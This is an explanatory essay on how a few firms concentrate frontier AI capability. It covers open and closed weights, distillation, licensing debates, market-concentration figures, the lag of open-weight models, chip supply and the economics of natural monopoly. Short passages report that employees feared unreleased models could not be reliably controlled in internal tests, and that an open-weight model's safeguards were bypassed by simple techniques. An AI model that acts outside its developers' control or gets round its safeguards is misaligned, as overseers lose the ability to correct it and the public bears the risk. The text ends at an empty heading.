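# Concentration of AI capability in a few firms: effects on innovation, surveillance and theft of the technology

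## What is the argument about a few firms controlling AI?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest commercial AI models. They sell access to their best models without handing over the models themselves. The customer sends a question to the company's computers, the model runs there, and the company sends back the answer. *The Great AI Rift*, an NDTV opinion piece, describes this as renting out intelligence.

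Other developers, many of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download, and some of these have come close to the leading ones. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, was free to download and rivalled the best American models, according to *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026). The dispute is about the most capable models, where a few organisations decide what everyone else can use and on what terms. Critics say this slows innovation, exposes users to surveillance, and leaves society with few options once somebody steals or copies a model. Defenders answer that only very large firms can pay for training such models, guard them properly and release them carefully.

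### Weights, APIs and distillation

A large model has billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is good. The weights are stored as a file. Anyone with that file and enough compute (the processing power needed to train and run models) can run the model, alter it and pass on a copy, while the original owner loses only exclusivity. The copy is worth having because running a model costs much less than making one. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) estimated that the most advanced models already cost tens of millions of dollars to create, and concluded that far more people could afford to misuse such a model than to create it.

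Suppose a clinic wants a model to sort patients' letters by urgency. It could download an open-weight model and run it on its own machine. The letters would stay in the building and nobody could take the model away, but nobody could repair it remotely. Or it could use a closed model, whose weights stay with the developer, and send each letter to the provider's computers through an API (a programming interface). The provider would do all the upkeep, but it could also monitor what the clinic sends, raise the price, change what the model will do, or end the service. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models in June 2026, when, according to Forlini, the Trump administration effectively forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, citing security concerns.

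The clinic could also save ten thousand of the closed model's answers and train its own small model to imitate them. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. The small model learns only from the answers, and the clinic never sees the closed model's weights.

Anderljung and colleagues list cases of both kinds of copying from early 2023. In February Meta announced its LLaMA model and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. Within a week users had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. In March a group at Stanford University made Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, for under $600 by training LLaMA further on sample answers from an OpenAI model. Later research suggests that models made this way do not match the abilities of the larger models they imitate.

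"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". According to Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, the Open Source Initiative's definition requires an open-source system to come with its complete training code and detailed information about its training data. Most open-weight releases include neither. The clinic could run and adapt such a model without learning how its developer built it.

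### Sellers, holders and gatekeepers

People who complain about concentration in AI may mean any of several things, and they often switch between them within a single argument.

Some people use "concentration" to mean a market with few sellers, where the problem is price and terms. Michele Catasta, the president of Replit, which sells a service built on other firms' models, raised this concern when he told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Counting sellers can mislead, though, because many businesses can resell access to the same closed model, and their customers all depend on one supplier.

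Others mean that few organisations hold the capability itself, whether or not they sell it. A laboratory could train an exceptional model, use it only internally and have no market share. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, treats this as the most dangerous case. He asks the reader to imagine that only one person had a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits, but Zuckerberg thinks courts would work better than they do today if everybody had one.

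Still others mean central control, in which a state or licensing body decides who may train or release a model. This can exist with many firms in the market. For example, governments license banks and drug manufacturers, two of the comparisons Anderljung and colleagues use, and there are many of both. The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was an act of central control, unrelated to the number of competing sellers.

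The distinction matters because fixing one of these conditions can worsen another. A licensing rule that keeps dangerous capability from reckless people may also reduce the number of sellers. Publishing a model's weights gives thousands of people access to it, but no government can then recall it, and its users still need chips, which few companies sell.

### Howard's argument of 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, tied these worries together early in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was replying to *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), a white paper by Anderljung and colleagues that OpenAI had posted on its website four days earlier, on 6 July.

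The white paper has 24 authors, several of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They used "frontier model" to mean a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. This is narrower than the usual meaning, a model at or near the highest general capability anyone has reached at the time. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear without warning, that safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable, and that models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. They proposed safety standards, reporting duties that would let regulators see what developers were doing, and enforcement. One option they considered for enforcement was requiring a government licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to develop one.

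Howard compared a general AI model to a computer or a pen, which people can use for any purpose, and argued that nobody can guarantee such a device will never cause harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep people away from the model and let them use only a narrow service, as ChatGPT was for GPT-4. The company's staff still have the whole model. They can retrain it for new tasks, study its inner workings and use it to build its successor faster than outsiders could, so their lead keeps growing. In Howard's view, licensing makes this worse because newcomers must get permission before trying to catch up, and the companies that the licensing board oversees have a reason to seek control of it, a problem economists call regulatory capture.

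Howard also objected that enforcing a rule about AI training could require surveillance. He believed that volunteers could connect ordinary machines, including gaming computers, over the internet and train a large model together, so the rule would have to cover those machines too. He quoted Yonadav Shavit, a researcher who had studied how chips might enforce such rules, as saying that exhaustive enforcement would mean "surveilling and policing individual citizens' use of their personal computers", which Shavit thought unacceptable. Shavit also co-wrote the white paper, and Howard thanks him for helping to strengthen the critique.

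Howard also argued that the controls would fail, because weights are only numbers and are trivially easy to copy. Anyone who could not compete without the full model would have a strong incentive to get it by bribery, blackmail or theft. A law-abiding organisation could train its own for about $100 million, which he thought hundreds of companies and most governments could afford. The full models would therefore go to the rich and to those with "the moral disregard to steal them", while the honest majority would have only the restricted service.

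The argument depends on how powerful AI becomes. Howard allowed that if progress stalled, licensing would merely be unnecessary, with some regulatory capture of a fairly valuable market. Licensing would be disastrous only if AI became the most powerful technology in history, which is the case the white paper was written to prepare for.

*Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* anticipated part of the objection. It said that only the highest-risk activities would justify licensing, that governments might subsidise smaller developers' compliance costs, and that regulators without enough expertise are vulnerable to capture by industry. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of the paper for a wider audience, expected the rules to apply to a "handful of well-resourced companies" and to spare nearly everyone else. They also acknowledged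 that co-authors from AI laboratories might bias the proposals towards those companies, and called that suspicion healthy. Howard argued that the paper ignored the gap in power between people who hold a full model and people who can only query it. In a footnote he added that he had not seen anyone else address it either.

The essay is now dated. Howard rated the best open models of July 2023 level with the cheaper, second-tier commercial ones and below GPT-4, whereas Kimi K3 stood much higher three years later. He was arguing against a proposal for licences. The nearest counterpart in late 2026 is the legislation that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), outlines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It covers risk assessments, outside testing and limits on speed. It would also let the government halt development of a model too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business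 Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

In July 2026 the argument resurfaced in a commercial form. The Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models, partly because of Kimi K3. Axios, in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, had described the two companies as jointly warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open models. On 24 July the chip maker Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with 25 signatories.

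The signatories argue first for access, then for safety. They say open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one from scratch, and use costly frontier models only for the problems that need them. In their view, customers also avoid depending on a single provider and keep control of their own data, while competition spreads from model developers to chips, cloud services and applications, and prices fall.

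Being closed does not make a model safe, the signatories write, because intruders can breach it, users can misuse it, and it can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. If a society relies on only a few such models, each becomes a "single point of failure", a part whose breakdown takes down everything that depends on it. Howard had used the same phrase in 2023. The signatories add that concentration weakens competition and leaves critical technology with a few providers. They acknowledge that developers lose control of weights on release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Their remedy is to let many people examine the models. They ask Washington to widen access to compute, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and hold off on "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation as a normal technique and would use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful extraction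 from closed models.

Anthropic published its answer, written by Amodei, on 27 July. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and that targeted legal and commercial measures were the right response to distillation. He wrote that a ban on use by American businesses would be pointless because the people to fear are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

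Amodei disputed the safety case for open weights. He saw no reason to assume that they make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. He wanted to settle the matter by testing both open and closed models before release. The main text of his reply does not address the argument about single points of failure.

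Amodei's main fear is a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government, above all China's, builds models stronger than America's and uses them for military superiority or repression at home. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the worst model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to an army. His other two requests are therefore to keep powerful chips out of China and to stop industrial-scale distillation, which he says lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips.

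### Who signed, and what each side sells

The first 25 signatories of the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Palantir, along with the investors Andreessen Horowitz, the French developer Mistral and the Linux Foundation. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described the three biggest companies missing from the list, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as those with most to gain from a crackdown on open weights. OpenAI had signed by 28 July, and by 3 August the list on Microsoft's page had passed 270 names, including Google, Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter, in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*.

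Forlini questioned the companies' stated reasons for supporting open models, which also serve their commercial interests. Nvidia sells hardware for running downloaded models. Two of its large customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, want to depend on it less, partly by designing their own chips, so users of open models could become its main market. Replit gets cheaper models that it can customise. Meta earns its money from advertising, as NDTV's columnist points out, so it can give model weights away at little cost and undercut rivals that charge for access. Even so, Meta launched its flagship model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026, then returned to open releases in August.

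Closed laboratories sell access to their models, so publishing the weights would give away their product. Axios reports that these companies stand to benefit when officials scrutinise open models more closely. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among the critics who say that such scrutiny could amount to regulatory capture. Amodei acknowledged the accusation and replied that protection from competition had never been his goal. He has also asked for curbs on distillation, which would protect what Anthropic sells, and a ban on selling powerful chips to China, which would close a market to Nvidia.

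OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by its interests, because it published open-weight models in 2025 but keeps its best systems behind an API. Forlini guesses that the company feared the government would dictate which models anyone may offer. OpenAI had just had to work "very closely with the government", in the words of its president, Greg Brockman, before it could release GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

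Some critics reject both camps. The Truthout article argues that an open-weight release gives the public a corporate product to use but no say over the data, labour or computers behind it. The letter's signatories include Nvidia, which leads the market for advanced AI chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead in cloud computing.

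## How concentrated is AI capability?

How concentrated AI capability is depends on the measure. Three companies receive most of what American businesses spend on access to AI models. But dozens of developers make such models, and the best one that anyone can download is about three months behind the best one on sale. The laboratories also have models that they don't sell to outsiders, which are missing from the usual figures.

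### Market share

People who call the market concentrated often cite an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together account for 88% of the AI that businesses use through APIs. It comes from *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. Menlo and an independent research firm surveyed 495 AI decision-makers at US companies between 7 and 25 November 2025, asking how their companies divided AI work among models. Menlo gave more weight to larger operations, checked the results against published financial figures where it could, and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of the spending, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and many smaller suppliers shared the other 12%.

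The 88% is therefore an estimate for the United States at one point in time, and by December 2026 it was a year old. It excludes consumers who subscribe to ChatGPT and the laboratories' own use.

Economists often reduce market shares to one number with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of 100 equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives big firms extra weight: one firm with 40% adds 1,600 points, while four firms with 10% each add only 400. For Menlo's three leaders:

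40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

The remaining 12% adds at most 144 points, if a single firm has all of it, and almost nothing if many tiny firms share it. This puts the index between 2,770 and 2,914, about the same as for a market of three and a half equal firms. In their 2023 merger guidelines, US antitrust agencies classify any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

Menlo Ventures' older figures show that the Herfindahl-Hirschman index can fall while the leading firms' combined share rises. At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 50% of the market, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an index of at least 2,693. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) put Anthropic at 32%, OpenAI at 25%, Google at 20% and Meta at 9%, which gives an index between 2,130 and 2,240. The index then climbed back above 2,700 as Anthropic grew and Llama lost share. The three leaders' combined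 share rose throughout, from 69% to 77% to 88%, even though no firm in 2025 was as dominant as OpenAI had been two years earlier.

*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, a survey by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts OpenAI's share of spending at about 56%. That share alone adds 3,136 points to the concentration index, so the market looks even more concentrated than in Menlo's data. The two surveys disagree about which firm leads, but either result would count as highly concentrated. Andreessen Horowitz also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. At least about 40% must therefore have used both, which makes it easier for them to move work from one to the other than you would expect from the shares alone.

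Measuring concentration by spending also understates the use of cheap models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models. In August 2026, eight of the ten most-used models there were open-weight, and seven of those were Chinese. Mozilla ranked the models by tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write and that providers bill for. Closed providers took 96% of the marketplace's revenue between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The two periods are about a year apart, but open-weight models are so much cheaper that both patterns could exist at once.

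OpenRouter's users are mostly start-ups and independent developers. But among large companies, Tully and colleagues found that Chinese open-weight models made up only 1% of enterprise API use in late 2025.

### Number of developers

The growing number of developers suggests that the market is opening up. According to *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), 9 developers were making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 were in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453. Much of that increase came from developers publishing more models each, with the average rising from between two and three to nearly ten.

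A count like this is a poor measure of who is ahead, because it gives every developer the same weight. The total would still be 47 if 44 of the developers were two years behind the other three.

The OECD's economists also count only the developers with a model on the "AI economic frontier", a line through the best performance available at each price. That number rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a developer typically stays on the line for only a few months. But a company can get onto the line by selling the cheapest mediocre model, so the eight are not all makers of top models. In the brief, the economists call the market "highly oligopolistic", and nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China.

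Mozilla reproduced the general capability index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, as of 1 September 2026. Closed models took the first four places, and open-weight models took the next four.

### How far behind are the open-weight models?

Rankings do not show how many months or years separate first place from fifth. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, tries to measure the distance in days. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as high on an index designed for comparisons over time. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind.

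The measured lag depends on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The method also can't measure how long open-weight models will take to reach a score that none of them has reached yet, such as the 368 points Claude Fable 5.2 had by December.

Most other estimates of how far open-weight models lag the frontier are longer. The research group Epoch AI collects its own on a page titled *Open-weight models*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, examines hacking ability separately. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Mozilla based its estimate on the length of the tasks that models can finish.

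| Published | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General capability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General capability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
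| October 2026 | Barry | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General capability | 93 days |

Much of the spread comes from the type of task. AISI gave models 70 short hacking problems, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks. One network attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short problems, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, and says it can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or persistence.

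The same unevenness shows up outside cybersecurity. In Mozilla's comparison, Kimi K3 came first in a contest where developers vote on website code, and it was half a point behind OpenAI's Sol at operating a computer through text commands. In professional knowledge work, though, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of head-to-head comparisons. The gap was wider still for finding several facts scattered through a very long text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. The companies that make the models ran most of these tests.

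Converting a gap in ability into months also requires assuming a rate of progress. Mozilla used data from METR, a nonprofit that rates a model by the longest task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models could, and the closed models' task length was doubling every 5.5 months. A factor of 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling, so the lag was 0.8 × 5.5, or 4.4 months. If closed models were doubling every three months instead, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 2.4 months. A short lag can therefore go with a large difference in what the models can do. On Epoch AI's general index in May 2026, the average lag of four months corresponded to 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

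The measured lag of open-weight models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, or that developers tune their models to them. If so, public benchmarks understate how far behind open-weight models are.

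Testing companies also change their indexes, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. In September Mozilla reported that the best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best Chinese model had 47 points and the leader 65. By then the leader was a newer, stronger model, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Raschka avoided this problem by using a separate index with a common scale.

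The lag narrowed between 2023 and the end of 2024 but may now be growing again. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* scored each model relative to the best of its own era, because old tests become too easy. On that scale, Meta's Llama 2 had 39.9 points in 2023 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 was within 1.5 points of GPT-4o. The LessWrong analysis puts the smallest lag in January 2025. Tom's Hardware's November article suggests that Chinese developers could fall nine months behind, because the US has tightened its rules on renting chips to them and American companies have made their models harder to distil.

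All these comparisons apply only if the user can run the open-weight model at full strength. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The clinic that wanted to sort its letters privately could download Kimi K3 but wouldn't have the hardware to run it. In September, the best open-weight model that fitted on one server was ten points behind the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and the best that fitted on one chip was 23 points behind. These gaps matter more to small organisations that want to run a model themselves.

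### Chips, cloud and capital

The equipment for making and running models comes from fewer firms than the models do. According to the OECD brief, Nvidia had 90% of the 2023 market for GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. That puts the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index at 8,100 or more, close to the 10,000 of a monopoly. The three biggest cloud providers had 74% of the world market that year, so the index for cloud services was at least 1,825, a minimum that assumes the three were equal in size.

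Both figures are old, and neither measures AI compute directly. The cloud share includes ordinary storage and web hosting. The chip share covers only GPUs, so it leaves out Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, doubled its shipments of TPU computing power in one quarter. Nvidia's share of all AI compute is therefore smaller than its share of GPUs, though still large.

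Capital spending is also concentrated. The five largest US technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the OECD brief cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

AI compute is more unevenly divided between countries than the race between their models would suggest. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's new AI compute since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. New capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At a steady rate, the latest twelve months account for roughly 60% of everything installed, so a country that cannot buy chips for a year loses much of its share.

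The country figures show where chips are located, but companies can rent chips abroad. Chinese developers have done this in data centres elsewhere in Asia, according to Tom's Hardware, so the new rental rules may hurt them. Even so, China has far less compute than America, yet its best open-weight model is only about three months behind on Raschka's measure. One possible reason, suggested by Amodei, is that distillation lets Chinese developers keep up with fewer chips. They may also use their chips more efficiently, and public benchmarks may understate the gap.

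### Models that outsiders cannot buy

Market shares, developer counts and benchmark lags are all based on models that people outside the laboratory can use. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, from general release and gave it to just over 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Logan Graham of Anthropic predicted that other companies would release models with similar abilities in 6 to 18 months.

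The wait was about five months. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own and that simple techniques could get round its safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in presenting such models as dangerous, but the five-month wait is close to Barry's estimate of six to seven months. During the wait, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The OECD brief warns that selective access of this kind can favour large incumbents in fields such as cloud services, operating systems, cybersecurity and finance.

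Some models are used only inside the company that built them. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 described one such model, called Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that staff used it heavily for coding, long autonomous tasks and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026). Mythos Preview outscored its own successor, which is a reason to be cautious about differences of a few points. Anthropic said that the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, and described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions that it never meant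 to sell. Mowshowitz suggested that it might be specialised for internal work, or so capable that Anthropic did not want rivals to have it.

The evidence from November points to a much larger gap. Axios spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the two companies for its story "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release". According to Business Today's summary of the story, *'Stop training new models'*, the unreleased models were far more capable than the public ones, and researchers had no reliable way to control them in internal tests. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

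Anonymous employees may exaggerate what unreleased models can do, but mathematicians can check a proof. According to Daily Sabah's summary, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, with an unreleased version of Claude. An internal OpenAI model contributed to proofs for hundreds of other problems. These proofs are weaker evidence of how far unreleased models are ahead of released ones, because a laboratory can spend far more compute on one problem than a customer would.

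Nobody has published a measurement, in months, of the gap between the laboratories' private models and the ones they release. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached his scores earlier with private models, which would make the true lag of open-weight models longer than 93 days. If Anthropic had a model as capable as Fable 5.1 two months before selling it, Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about five months behind the company. The gap could also widen without any change in market share. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even at a commercial cost. If training continues but releases slow down, the laboratories' own staff will use better and better models while customers and competitors see the same products.

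## Why do so few firms lead, and what does scale provide?

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, so a developer with many customers needs to recover less from each one than a small rival does. This fall in average cost, called economies of scale, is the main reason why few firms lead. Scarce chips and staff, data from users, ownership of several stages of production, and models that help build their successors may add to the advantage.

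### One training bill, many customers

Suppose training a model costs $2 billion, serving it costs $1 per unit of use, and customers want 10 billion units. A single firm supplying everyone would spend $2 billion on training and $10 billion on serving, or $1.20 a unit. If five firms each trained their own model and won a fifth of the customers, each would spend $2 billion on training and $2 billion on serving, or $2.00 a unit. Together they would spend $20 billion, $8 billion more than the single firm, because of the four additional training runs.

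Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can meet all the demand more cheaply than two or more firms could. The market in the example is one, because each additional firm adds $2 billion to the total cost. But low cost does not guarantee a low price. A lone seller with costs of $1.20 might charge $2.50, and customers would be better off with five firms charging $2.00.

The cost of having several firms also depends on the size of the market. With n equal firms, a training cost F, a serving cost c and total demand Q, average cost is c + nF/Q. The second term shrinks as demand grows:

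| Number of firms | Average cost at 10 billion units | Average cost at 100 billion units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.20 | $1.02 |
| 2 | $1.40 | $1.04 |
| 3 | $1.60 | $1.06 |
| 5 | $2.00 | $1.10 |

At 100 billion units, five firms would still spend $8 billion more than one, but that would add only about 8% to the total. If training costs also rose tenfold, the original percentage gap would return. So the number of firms a market can support depends on whether training costs grow faster than demand.

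Anthropic's figures give some evidence that demand has outgrown fixed costs for at least one of the leading firms. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) used the company's October 2026 prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, to estimate the cost of compute for training, research and internal use. The estimate was at least $1.20 billion in the first half of 2025 and at least $5.93 billion in the first half of 2026. That is a fivefold rise, while revenue rose 14-fold, from $1.16 billion to $16.29 billion. For each dollar of revenue, this compute cost at least $1.03 in the first period and at least 36 cents in the second.

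Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026, and about two and a half times as much on fixed compute. In the example, training costs only a fifth as much as serving, so the real economies of scale may be much larger. But Anthropic's research spending covers experiments and staff use as well as the training of finished models. The company also chooses how much to spend, and a firm with no rivals could spend less.

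Small developers spend more on research compute relative to their revenue. Epoch AI compared Anthropic's 2025 spending with that of two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of the year, nearly seven times its revenue. MiniMax spent $142 million in the first nine months, 2.7 times its revenue. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion over the whole year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI treats with some caution. That spending was about 11 times Z.ai's annual rate.

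Even so, one of Z.ai's GLM models was only months behind the frontier in the AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026. Z.ai probably had a larger budget by then and may have gained from distillation, but its record suggests that a developer can stay within months of the leaders on a small fraction of their money.

### What weakens a natural monopoly

The example assumes that the five products are identical, that a model does not become outdated, that one firm can serve everybody, and that nobody can copy the model cheaply. None of these assumptions fully holds for AI.

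Customers may want more than one model if, say, one is better at code and another at long documents. In the example, five firms cost 80 cents a unit more than one firm. If the choice is worth more than that to the average customer, five firms are better value despite the duplication. Many businesses already use both OpenAI and Anthropic, though some may just want a fallback.

*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four scenarios that differ in how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one. In "Brent Crude AI", models are interchangeable, like crude oil, but only very large companies can afford to produce them. In "Big AI", models stay distinct and each generation needs more compute, data and capital than the last. In "Generic AI", models are cheap and interchangeable, and in "Specialized Frontiers", different developers lead in different fields.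 Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the current valuations of the frontier laboratories.

Models also go out of date quickly, and having to replace them more often would increase a single supplier's cost advantage. If firms had to train a new model twice a year, the average cost would rise to $1.40 with one supplier and $3.00 with five. But each new generation also gives rivals another chance to take the lead, because last year's training run is little help against this year's models. That fits the OECD's finding that developers stay on its price-performance frontier for only a few months.

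Limited capacity can also make room for rivals. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. If the single firm in the example could supply only 6 billion units, a second firm would have to supply the other 4 billion. Their average costs would be about $1.33 and $1.50 per unit, and they would spend $14 billion in total. One firm would spend $12 billion if it had the capacity to supply all 10 billion units.

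Cheap copying removes most of the cost of rivals each training their own model. If four rivals could each imitate the $2 billion model for $100 million, five sellers could supply the market at an average cost of $1.24 a unit. With a fifth of the market each, an imitator would break even at $1.05 a unit, while the firm that trained the model would need $2.00. Copying therefore makes a single seller unnecessary, but it also makes firms less willing to pay for the next training run.

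### Korinek and Vipra's analysis

The economist Anton Korinek and the technology-policy researcher Jai Vipra revised their view of the market for foundation models, which are large general models that developers can adapt to many uses, as it changed. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023), written when GPT-4 was well ahead of every rival, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly. The published article, *Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025), described fierce competition among the leaders, alongside economies of scale and scope that may bring more concentration later. Economies of scope arise because one model can serve many industries, from copyediting to health advice, so its training cost is spread across them.

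*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), the working paper behind the article, contains the evidence that changed their minds. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had passed the original GPT-4. In a ranking where users vote between two answers, OpenAI's best model was expected to beat Google's only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut its output price by 92% in less than 20 months, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

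Korinek and Vipra compared this to Bertrand competition, in which firms selling near-identical products undercut each other until the price equals the cost of producing one more unit. In the example that price is $1, and none of the five firms would ever recover its $2 billion. Unless investors keep covering the losses, firms have to differentiate their products, find other income or leave the market. Korinek and Vipra saw a precedent in digital platforms, where many firms lost money for years before a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

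They named four forces behind that shake-out: economies of scale and scope, network effects, feedback from data, and users' reluctance to switch. Network effects, where a product becomes more useful as more people join, are much weaker for AI models than for social networks. They thought the other three applied to AI as well, and added a fifth, AI that speeds up AI research. They also considered market growth, which works in the opposite direction. Rising training costs reduce the number of firms a market of a given size can support, but better models make the market bigger. They did not claim to know which effect would be larger.

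Anthropic no longer sells at prices near cost. After paying to serve its customers, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware. This may be partly because customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) forecasts that the market will come to resemble an electricity grid, with several providers, near-commodity prices and most of the value going to users. That may still happen, but Anthropic's margin is higher than a commodity seller could earn.

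The electricity comparison is only partly reassuring, because power stations can compete but the wires that carry their electricity are a standard example of a natural monopoly. Chips and data centres could be the equivalent of the wires, and Gahntz expects their suppliers to profit in all four scenarios.

### Scarce chips and staff

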